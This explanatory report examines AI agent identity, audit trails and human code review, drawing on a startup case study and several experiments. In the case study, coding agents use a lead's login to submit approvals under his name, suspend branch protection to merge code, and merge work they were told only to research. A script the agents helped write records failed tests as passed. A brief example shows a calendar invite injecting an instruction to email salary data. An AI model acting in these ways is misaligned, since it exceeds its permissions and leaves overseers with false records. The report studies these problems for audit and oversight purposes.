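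Neither kind of token would reach GitHub, which issues its own. The repository tool would have to check the company's token and then push with a GitHub credential, so GitHub would still record only the application. The tool could supply this last missing detail by logging the contents of the company's token beside the hash of the commit it pushed.

### Agent identity in Codex

OpenAI has experimented with signed identities for Codex agents. Four changes registered agents and their tasks and attached signed identity statements to Codex's requests to OpenAI. adrian-openai submitted the last of these, *Use AgentAssertion downstream behind use_agent_identity* (2026), in April 2026. According to *Agent Identity in Codex CLI*, the changes covered the main agent but not delegation to sub-agents.

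The Codex commit log by Bolin (2026) and other OpenAI developers shows that OpenAI removed all of that version on 21 April, including the code for the setting that turned it on. The developers then began adding it back in smaller pieces, as a separate way for Codex to sign in.

OpenAI's user documentation, *Access tokens*, uses "agent identity" in a less ambitious sense, to mean a token that represents the ChatGPT user who created it. The token is therefore closer to that user's login than to an account for the agent. If Ruth creates one for a nightly job, the job appears under her identity in the company's OpenAI records. Administrators can see who created each token, and a descriptive name such as `nightly-docs-check` helps show what it is for.

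OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a newer option that is closer to an application with short-lived tokens. An automated job proves its identity with a token from the customer's identity system, and OpenAI exchanges this for its own short-lived token. That token can represent a service account instead of a person. For Codex, this option was still in beta in November 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, one rule can still let many jobs act as the same account, so the account alone doesn't show which job acted, as with shared bots. OpenAI recommends separate rules where a company wants clearer audit attribution. It allows 50 active rules per identity provider, which is enough for one per agent role in most teams, but not one per session.

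All these credentials sign Codex in to OpenAI, not GitHub. To connect activity on the two services, an auditor needs to know what Codex did during the run. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, and the reader has to work out why. Codex can export prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a company's monitoring system, and OpenAI's *Governance* describes a separate service for exporting detailed activity logs. If the tool results include the hash of the refund commit, the auditor can match GitHub's record of the commit to the prompt that led to it.

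### What NIST is asking for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidance on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project in February with several aims that bear on Ruth's case:

- Access systems should be able to tell agents from people.
- Companies should be able to link an agent to the user who delegated authority to it.
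- Logs should link each action to the agent that took it.
- Companies should track where prompts and other inputs came from.

The paper suggests software development and deployment as one possible test case. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so its scope is a fairly good fit for a company auditing its own coding agents.

Booth and colleagues leave the difficult parts as questions for the public, including whether the details of an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to link an agent's actions back to human authorization, and how to keep logs that agents can't tamper with. Surapani and colleagues describe the paper as calling for such logs, but it doesn't require them. Booth and colleagues plan to build on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs. They don't call for agents to have personal names.

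The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), whose *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* announces a talk on how those responses shaped a planned demonstration project. NIST has also begun a series of articles on the subject. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed in October.

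In September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. This protection matters for auditing as well as security, because if someone steals the refund worker's token and pushes code with it, every check will pass and the records will attribute the push to the refund worker.

### What a valid credential doesn't prove

Suppose the company does all this well. The token names Ruth, the orchestrator and the refund worker, nobody has stolen a key, and the auditor can find the full instructions through the log. The auditor then has good evidence of which worker pushed the rounding error and who it was working for.

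This doesn't show that Ruth wanted the tickets rounded separately. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key's holder signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the result. They argue that more cryptography can't provide the second kind of proof, because a model's reasoning comes between the request and the action. Ruth authorized a change to accept euros and may never have thought about rounding.

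A credential also doesn't show that the agent followed its instructions. The worker might have ignored the orchestrator's instruction to round the total once, or obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a bug report. In either case, it would push the code with the same valid key.

Tight permissions can stop some of these failures. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant asked to summarise a user's meetings for the week. A calendar invitation contains a line telling it to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The system refuses because the user only gave it permission to read the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognise the line as an attack. But the refund worker made the rounding error while changing the refund code, which was its job, so permissions that let it do the job would also have allowed the mistake. A test that compared each refund with what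 the customer had paid would have been more likely to catch it.

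## Approvals and merges made through a person's account

An agent that borrows a developer's login can approve and merge code under the developer's name. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is the startup's technical lead, and most of its agents worked through his GitHub account. His study is the closest field evidence on whether agents need their own identities, because it compares GitHub's records with transcripts of what the agents did.

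Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it would protect their confidential documents. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent auditor reports on the controls a company uses to protect its systems and data. Bashi AI would have to explain how every code change reached its product.

### Why a second person's approval counts as evidence

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, including CC8.1, which covers code changes. Under CC8.1, a company should authorize, document, test and approve changes, among other steps, according to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Notes called points of focus add that approval should come before a change goes live and that the company should have a process for emergencies. A company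 can adapt these notes to its circumstances, and an audit doesn't have to cover every one.

CC8.1 doesn't specify who must approve a change. But the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and they now call for separating duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work, according to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* by the audit firm Wolf & Company. Companies often implement this by requiring a second person to approve each change. METR, which evaluates AI models, states in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* that only people other than those making a change can approve it.

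Bashi AI's rule allowed a change into the main line of code or into production only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. An auditor can quickly check any change against this rule using GitHub's records of its approval and tests. The approval is good evidence of a second opinion as long as each account represents one person.

Auditors can also accept other kinds of evidence. *Devops Audit Developers With Access To Production* (2012), by the audit firm Schellman, describes companies that let the same people write and release code, and compensate with traceable automated authorizations and close monitoring of logs. An auditor might therefore accept a control that relies on an agent's review if the company described it accurately, which Bashi AI's records did not do.

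### How the study worked

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. An orchestrator handed out work and merged the results, a project-management session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and other sessions wrote code. All of these sessions used his login, which also had permission to change the rules protecting the repository. The company's two other engineers ran agents through their own accounts.

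Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He searched about 2,240 session transcripts for commands that approved or merged pull requests, and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. He checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the ones he searched go back only to 14 September.

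He also tested whether each merge had the evidence the rule required, using GitHub's records rather than assuming that GitHub had enforced the rule. A merge passed if it met both of these conditions:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the final version before the merge, and nothing had cancelled or replaced that approval.
2. The latest required test run on the same version had started, finished and passed before the merge.

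The table leaves out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates software libraries.

| Period | Merges | Merges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main line | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The whole test takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it regularly.

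Manji studied his own conduct. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The main counts come from saved records, which limits how much his memory or preferences could affect them, but he acknowledges that having an engineer re-run the test would be a stronger check. The study covers only one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. It shows that agents can fill an approval record in this way, but not how many companies have the same problem.

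### Behind a perfect approval record

Manji associates 657 of the 786 pull requests with agents. Only 229 of these, or 35%, had an explicit marker such as a co-author line. He attributed the other 428 to agents because they came from his account, where agents did nearly all the work. Transcripts were available for 342 of the 428 and confirmed that an agent had opened 330. At that rate, he would have opened about 15 of the 428 himself.

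The markers were also misleading about who used agents. They appeared on 170 of the 236 pull requests from the engineers' accounts (72%), but on only 59 of the 487 from the lead's account (12%). An auditor who relied on them would conclude that the lead, Manji, rarely used agents, even though agents had opened almost all of his pull requests.

Agents had also taken over the lead's approvals. From 28 September, when the team began working under the review rule, his account approved 86 pull requests from his colleagues, and an agent submitted every approval. In most cases, the agent used a script that approved a change only if all its tests had passed. The script didn't assess the code, but the project-management session had usually reviewed it first.

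For the 263 merges into the main line during the enforced period, the required approval came from these accounts:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent | An engineer's, with an agent marker | 57 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent | An engineer's, without a marker | 14 |

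The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%, whose only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's login. If the rule had accepted only the engineers' approvals, the pass rate for the main line would have fallen from 100% to 73%. In 57 of the 71, an agent had also helped write the change, but the record showed one person checking another's work.

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to choose changes from production and to treat these approvals as his own.

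### Who acted and who decided

GitHub's records showed which account approved each change, and the transcripts showed which session submitted the approval. Neither showed who decided to accept the change, and a rule about second opinions is meant to control who makes that decision.

Manji sometimes decided to accept a change himself and had a session submit the approval, and sometimes left the decision to a session whose job was to look for faults. GitHub recorded both kinds of approval identically, and he kept no record of his own. Some of the 71 approvals may therefore reflect a human decision, but nobody can now tell which.

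The transcripts might have narrowed this down, since they would include any instruction to approve that he typed into a session, but the paper gives no count of these instructions. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether he had read the code before giving them.

Suppose the review agent at the ticket company had approved the refund code through the login of Ruth's manager. The pull request would look the same whether the manager had studied the rounding and told the agent to approve it or had been at lunch when the agent did so.

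#### What public data can miss

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) found a similar gap in public projects. They traced 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, most of them from mid-2025, from opening to merge or closure. They classed an account as an agent's if GitHub marked it as a bot or its login contained a word such as "copilot". These accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change and the bot only executed the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person could have set up automatic merging beforehand. Chung and Hassan conclude that the logs show who executed a merge but not who decided to merge.

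Chung and Hassan treat the 21 merges as an upper limit on how often agents acted on their own authority. The Bashi AI study suggests that this limit could be too low. Chung and Hassan's method would probably have classed the lead's account as human, along with all 317 merges it made from 28 September (excluding the library bot's), even though agents had issued, scheduled or scripted at least 310 of them.

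The same problem may affect Chung and Hassan's comparison of tools. They report that agents started at least 96% of the pull requests involving Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while people started at least 95.6% of those involving OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. They used the first commit to identify who started the work. Since Codex and Claude Code normally put the developer in the author field, part of the difference may come from how the tools credit commits by default.

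### What the two engineers said about their reviews

Most merges in the enforced period rested on an engineer's approval, but an agent may have done much of the reviewing there too. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he asked them five questions. Three asked them to rate a statement out of 5:

| Statement | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understood every changed line | 3 | 4 |
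| Reviewing agents' work takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know whether a person or an agent prepared the pull request | 2 | 3 |

The first engineer used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the findings, read the draft that would appear under their name and decided whether to post it. This is a human decision, and a more informed one than approving a change unseen. But a person who checks an agent's findings can still miss whatever the agent missed.

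Knowing that an agent had prepared a change didn't alter the first engineer's approach, which was to use review agents and then test their findings against real data. The second engineer didn't say whether it made a difference. Both thought their reviews were most useful when they tested the code against something outside the change. The first engineer, for example, found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, though the automated checks had passed.

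GitHub's approval field could not record such distinctions. Just after the study period, the first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the changes without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead of approving conditionally.

These two people were answering their manager's questions, so their accounts can illustrate how an approval comes about but can't establish what reviewers usually do. Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that, even before coding agents, an approval recorded an action but not what the reviewer understood. They cite an earlier study at Microsoft in which only 14% of review comments were about defects.

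### When the agents could change the rules

Agents using the lead's login could control the review rule as well as approve changes under it. Between 25 September and 1 October, agents several times suspended the protection on a branch, merged code and restored the protection. In the transition period, 17 changes entered the main line or production without prior approval. Thirteen of them were approved afterwards, and the other four were never approved.

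Most of this happened during a recorded security emergency, and CC8.1's points of focus allow for urgent changes. The emergency might explain why someone suspended the rule, but the agents' access was still a weakness because the same login could approve a change, merge it and turn off the requirement for approval. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, though the transcripts wouldn't show a change a person made on GitHub's website.

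Written instructions didn't reliably limit the agents either. In August, an agent merged two pull requests even though Manji's team had told it only to research and report. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 had no technical barrier to enforce them.

Some records that the agents helped write were also wrong. During the emergency, a merge script checked a general status instead of the required test and recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The company's change log repeated the error. An auditor with only the log would have found a complete but false explanation of why those changes were safe to merge.

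### What separate agent accounts would have revealed

If each of Manji's agents had used its own account, much of what he learned from the transcripts would have been visible on GitHub:

| Event | What GitHub showed | What separate accounts would show | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 487 pull requests | The lead opened them | Which agent opened each one | How much a person contributed |
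| Approving the 71 merges | The lead approved them | An agent approved them | Whether the lead had decided |
| Merging seven pull requests on 14 October | The lead merged them | The orchestrator merged them | Who had agreed to the plan |
| Posting the first engineer's reviews | The engineer posted them | The same, if the engineer still posted them | What the engineer had read |

Naming the agent would have helped most with the approvals, and a plain account name such as `review-agent` would have been enough. An auditor could then have counted the merges that only an agent had approved, without a transcript or Manji's cooperation, even after the 30-day limit on transcripts had passed.

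Separate accounts would have helped the auditor less with the merges on 14 October. Agents had built a change as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one before. The orchestrator merged seven of them in 58 seconds. Six of the seven had approvals only for earlier versions, and their tests hadn't yet started. The rule didn't cover these intermediate branches, so nothing stopped the merges. The combined change later received a new approval and passed the required test before it entered the main line. Separate accounts would have shown that an agent made the seven merges, but GitHub's records already showed that the approvals were out of date.

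Separate accounts for agents would have made the record more accurate, but they could also have let the lead assign a task to an agent and approve the result without involving a second person. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so when agents opened pull requests through the lead's account, he needed an engineer to approve them. If the agents had used their own accounts, he could have approved the pull requests himself. This could have applied to the 185 merges in which an engineer approved a pull request from the lead's account.

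GitHub closes this loophole for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a pull request, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number. A company that sets up accounts for other agents would need to enforce a similar rule itself.

### Why GitHub can count an agent's approval

An agent needs permission to open pull requests to do its job. On GitHub, the same permission lets it submit reviews, as Manji explains. If the ticket company gave its refund worker and its review agent separate accounts, the refund worker could open a pull request and the review agent could approve it. This would satisfy a rule that requires only an approval from a different account, even though no person was involved.

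GitHub now offers a similar arrangement. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approvals can count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or for particular repositories, and can limit it to certain files. If someone adds a commit after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval.

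A few days earlier, GitHub had extended Copilot's full review to pull requests that Copilot's own cloud agent writes. The September announcement includes no exception for these pull requests, so Copilot may be able to both write a change and give the approval that the change needs. The ticket company could reduce this risk by letting Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to payment code.

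Such an approval at least appears under Copilot's name, so an auditor can see that an agent gave it and ask whether company policy allowed that. At Bashi AI, the approvals appeared under a person's name, and an auditor would have had no reason to ask.

Contracts don't settle who should have checked the code either. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation and terms of several coding tools. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and approves those below a risk level the customer sets. Farrag and Saber found nothing described in the documentation they collected that would record whether the user had done the required check. It is easy to be wrong about something being missing, and when other readers tested eight of Farrag and Saber's claims of this kind, they refuted five.

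### Counting only people's approvals

Manji proposes a combination of three measures:

- **Separate identities.** Each agent role has its own account, and only people can change the protection settings.
- **Approvals from people.** A file in the repository lists the people responsible for the code, whom GitHub calls code owners, and the rule requires an approval from one of them. Agents can still review code and merge approved changes, but their approvals don't meet the requirement.
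- **A decision record that agents can't write.** The person approves the change directly, through an account that no agent can use.

The second measure addresses the weakness in GitHub's permissions by changing which approvals count rather than trying to stop agents from submitting them. The file would have to cover the whole project, including itself, or an agent might be able to change the list without a listed person's approval.

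The decision record has to come through a separate channel because an agent that can approve a change can also write "Manji agreed to this" in a comment. A session identifier has the same weakness unless the system ties it to the agent's own account. A login the agent can't access would make the person's approval much better evidence. The approval still wouldn't prove that the person had read every line, so Manji recommends that teams state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, for example, an approval could mean that the reviewer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.

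The extra work looks manageable for a small company. From 28 September to 16 October, agents submitted 88 approvals that remained valid on the engineers' pull requests, or between four and five a day. Manji could have submitted that many himself, although he would have had to repeat some after later changes. Having people submit every approval would be impractical for a company that merges as many changes as Anthropic. Such a company would have to reserve people's approval for riskier code or accept agents' approvals openly.

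During the study, Bashi AI put only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist into practice. Its merge tools now read the required test instead of a general status. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Before the auditor tests the company's controls, he plans to give the agents their own identities and start requiring a person's approval. He also plans to tell the auditor about the approvals agents submitted in his name.

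## How names and labels affect human reviewers

Manji's proposal to count only people's approvals depends on those people reading the code with some care, and an agent's name could affect how carefully they read. If the refund code came from "Oscar from Payments" instead of `refund-worker-3`, Ruth might trust it more, because Oscar sounds like a colleague who has already checked the work. She might instead read it more sceptically, or not notice the name.

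### Documents from an AI employee

The closest experiment, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), used office documents. It surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance, then invited them back about a week later to spend 20 minutes reviewing five documents with deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis.

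The documents were the same for every manager in a given field, but the introduction varied at random:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Place in the company | None | Reports to the manager and is on the organisation chart | Same as ALEX-3 |
| Time with the manager | Recent | Six months | Six months |

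Across all 813 managers, describing the AI as an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. The effects appeared only among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, who were 23% of those surveyed:

| Result among these managers | With the AI tool | Change with the AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | Down 0.07 (16%) |
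| Share of errors caught | 0.37 | Down 0.07 (19%) |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | Up 22 points (44%) |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

The accuracy score, known as F1, combines two measures. Recall (*R*) is the share of errors the manager caught, and precision (*P*) is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

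F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a document has 20 errors and a manager flags 10 places, 7 of them correctly, then recall (*R*) is 0.35, precision (*P*) is 0.7 and F1 is about 0.47. F1 falls if the manager misses errors or raises false alarms.

This probably explains why sources report two different figures. Wiles and colleagues' abstract describes the 16% fall in F1 as a fall in "error catching". *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Boston Consulting Group's (BCG's) summary of a Harvard Business Review article on the study, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. BCG employs three of the paper's four authors. Its figure is closest to the 19% fall in recall and may come from a slightly different version of the analysis. More seriously, the summary presents the effect as applying to managers in general, although the full sample showed no such effect.

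#### How strong the subgroup result is

If the 23% share held in the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. That is a small sample for a claim about how companies should describe their software. The AI-employee label affected these managers differently from the rest, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for accuracy and the 1% level for requests for review, but only at the 10% level for responsibility. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance but don't say whether they also registered this subgroup comparison.

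The study randomly assigned the label each manager saw, but not which companies had put AI on their charts. For example, 31% of the companies that had done so had more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, being in the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, but some other difference between the companies could still explain it.

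The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a name. ALEX-3 had a name, employee status, a manager and six months' service, while the tool had none of these. The introductions presented the documents as the managers' own work in the tool group, but as a subordinate's work for the others. Ruth would still be delegating the refund code if she called the agent a tool, so the label might not make her as careful as the managers in the tool group. The study also didn't test code review.

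#### Passing the work on, or asking for help

Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the paper, interprets the extra requests for review as "passing the buck" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). The paper's data partly support a more favorable interpretation. Managers gained three reward tickets if they asked for another reviewer after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. Most managers caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. In companies with AI on the org chart, the AI-employee label raised the share of correct choices by about 17 percentage points.

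These managers checked less well but were better at getting help when they needed it. Whether this would protect the ticket company depends on the second reviewer. If Ruth passes Oscar's code to a colleague who assumes she has already read it, both will have approved it with very little checking.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that people treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as someone else's. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article on the study, a manager describes an agent called Kevin at their organisation. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles and colleagues point out that a company can't discipline Kevin, so it can only hold people to account, even though they feel less responsible.

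Some press accounts overstate the results. Average accuracy in the full sample was almost identical for all three labels, but HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* claims that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, the experimental label had no detectable effect on managers' fear of being replaced, although Rogelberg reports that the AI-employee label increased it. That fear was associated with how managers' own companies described AI. The label also didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI, which is a common reason for calling AI an employee.

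Wiles and colleagues don't conclude that companies should stop naming agents. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies may name agents or put them on a chart if they manage the change in behaviour. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner and setting minimum standards for reviewing important work. A company could do both with an agent called `refund-worker-3`.

### AI and seniority labels on code

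Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested labels on code. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Two had two deliberate bugs each, one had four, and the last, a game of noughts and crosses, had none. Each piece came with two labels that varied at random:

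- The author was either a Level 1 engineer, a junior grade, or a Principal engineer.
- The commit message stated either that the author had used AI or that the author had not.

The engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence. The AI label changed the competence rating by −0.034 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. The interval includes zero, so Butler and colleagues detected no penalty, although a small one remains possible. The label had no detectable effect on any other measure.

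A senior title raised the competence rating by 0.178 and the code rating by 0.148. Both junior and senior engineers considered identical code less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

These results measure reviewers' opinions of the code, not how many bugs they found, so they can't be compared directly with the drop in errors caught by the subgroup in Wiles and colleagues' study. The closest proxy for reviewers' behaviour was the number of comments each left, which neither label changed. An engineer could think better of a Principal's code and still check it just as closely.

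#### Why earlier studies found a penalty

Butler and colleagues compare their result with three earlier studies, two of them on code review. Schilke and Reimann found in thirteen experiments, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, that people place less trust in those who disclose using AI. In one of the code review studies, at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Only 41% of the staff there had, whereas nearly 98% of the engineers in Butler's study used AI to write code. Butler's study was large enough to detect a penalty of the size Gai and colleagues found, so familiarity with AI is a plausible explanation for the different results.

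A brain-scan study by Huang and colleagues, which predates large language models, found that engineers rejected code labelled as machine-written more often than code labelled as human-written. The machine had supposedly worked alone, whereas the code in Butler's study had a human author who had used AI as a tool.

A Claude Code commit that lists Ruth as the author and Claude as a co-author resembles Butler's label, while a Copilot commit with the agent in the author field is closer to Huang's. Butler's result is therefore decent evidence that Claude Code's co-author credit won't bias reviewers who use AI every day, but much weaker evidence about Copilot's author credit.

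Some engineers may also never have noticed the AI label, in which case it couldn't have affected them. At least some did notice, since engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label and in 7 of 236 on code without it. But Butler and colleagues didn't ask engineers whether they had noticed the label.

#### What a human-sounding name might bring with it

If a senior title improves opinions of a person's code, calling an agent "Principal Payments Engineer" might do the same for the agent's code. Butler's study didn't test this, because every author in it was supposedly human. Reviewers might ignore a title that an agent plainly hasn't earned. A company that wants neutral reviews still has good reason to prefer `refund-worker`, which describes the job without implying any skill.

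Personal names might bring other biases. Butler and colleagues cite a study in which GitHub projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, but less often when it was visible. In more than two million code reviews at Google, women, older engineers and engineers who weren't white received more pushback than others. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent with a woman's name gets more pushback than one with a man's name.

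Reviewers may not be able to report such effects reliably. Butler and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the code authors' profile pictures, but only 2% said they had. Garfinkel's reviewers may well look at his agent's robotic owl, but that wouldn't necessarily change what they think of the code.

Reviewers' accounts suggest that the person behind the code matters more to them than the agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents didn't consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, someone who would answer questions, and an identifiable owner after the merge. An agent's name provides none of these unless it leads reviewers to a person.

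### Who gets the blame when something goes wrong

The subgroup in Wiles's study took less responsibility when an AI employee had done the work. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that working with an AI can increase a person's share of the blame. The paper reports four studies with 1,801 people in total.

Participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. The bank then discovered that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay. Participants weren't told which member had caused the problem. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on one particular human member. In some studies they imagined being that person, and in others they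 judged a stranger.

The human's blame score was between 7 and about 14 points higher when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person. In the first study, for example, people gave themselves 47.8 when paired with an AI and 40.8 when paired with a colleague, so even with an AI partner they didn't put most of the blame on themselves.

The second study suggests that a little under half of the increase in the human's responsibility came from participants thinking the AI had less freedom to decide what to do. The effect was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial information.

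The two papers compare different things:

| | Wiles and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | An AI employee with an AI tool | An AI teammate with a human teammate |
| Participants' task | Find errors in documents | Judge an imagined mistake |
| When they assigned responsibility | After their own review | After an investigation had found fault |
| Person's position | The AI's manager | The AI's teammate |

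So both results can be right. A manager may feel less responsible for a budget ALEX-3 wrote than for one made with a tool, but more responsible for it than for one a human subordinate wrote.

Wiles and colleagues also compared how much responsibility managers gave themselves when the subordinate was an AI and when it was a person. In companies with no AI on the organization chart, managers gave themselves about 4 points more when it was an AI, the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, but the difference could easily be chance. In companies with AI on the chart, they gave themselves about 6 points less. So some disagreement remains, and experience of working with official "AI employees" may be part of the reason.

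Timing could matter too. Before anyone finds the rounding error, an employee-like label might encourage Ruth to leave the checking to Oscar. After customers lose money, her colleagues might decide that Oscar had little choice and blame her. Neither paper followed the same people through both stages, but this combination would be the worst for Ruth, which is another reason to settle who owns the agent's work before it starts.

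### How often anyone reviews agents' code

Labels can bias a review only if there is one. Duma and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects from the AIDev dataset:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By agents and people | 4,034 | 12% |
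| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

People visibly took part in about 16% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because a maintainer can read and merge a change without commenting. Rahman and colleagues report that when people did comment, they were often directing the agent rather than independently assessing its code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests and 37.9% of people's, a smaller gap than the 61% figure alone might suggest.

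The same study shows that a label can change whether a review counts as independent, even if it doesn't change how anyone reads the code. Ruth is a second person checking the refund code if Oscar is its author, but she is checking her own work if Oscar is a tool. Using the same pull requests, *3100 Opinions* found that independent review had become more common when agents were counted as authors and much less common when they were counted as tools. A company could therefore improve its figures by renaming its tools as authors, without reviewing any more code. GitHub avoids this by not letting developers use their own approval on a pull request they asked Copilot to write, a rule that depends on who requested the work.

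AI review isn't an obvious replacement for human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Projects may leave their least promising pull requests to AI reviewers, so this gap doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse. But an audit record should distinguish the two kinds of review, since they tend to go with different outcomes.

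### Why reviewers miss defects even when they look

Ruth could take her review seriously and still approve the rounding error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

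They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The table shows how far they got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28, including two by another route |

Most people checked the work, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, which resembles Ruth's, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, Ruth would have needed to test an order of several tickets for which rounding each price gave a different total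 from rounding the sum.

#### Confidence is poor evidence of a good review

In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

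An auditor trying to judge whether Ruth's approval meant anything would learn very little from a box where she declares herself confident. A note of what she tested would be much more useful, because it would show that she never tried an order with several tickets.

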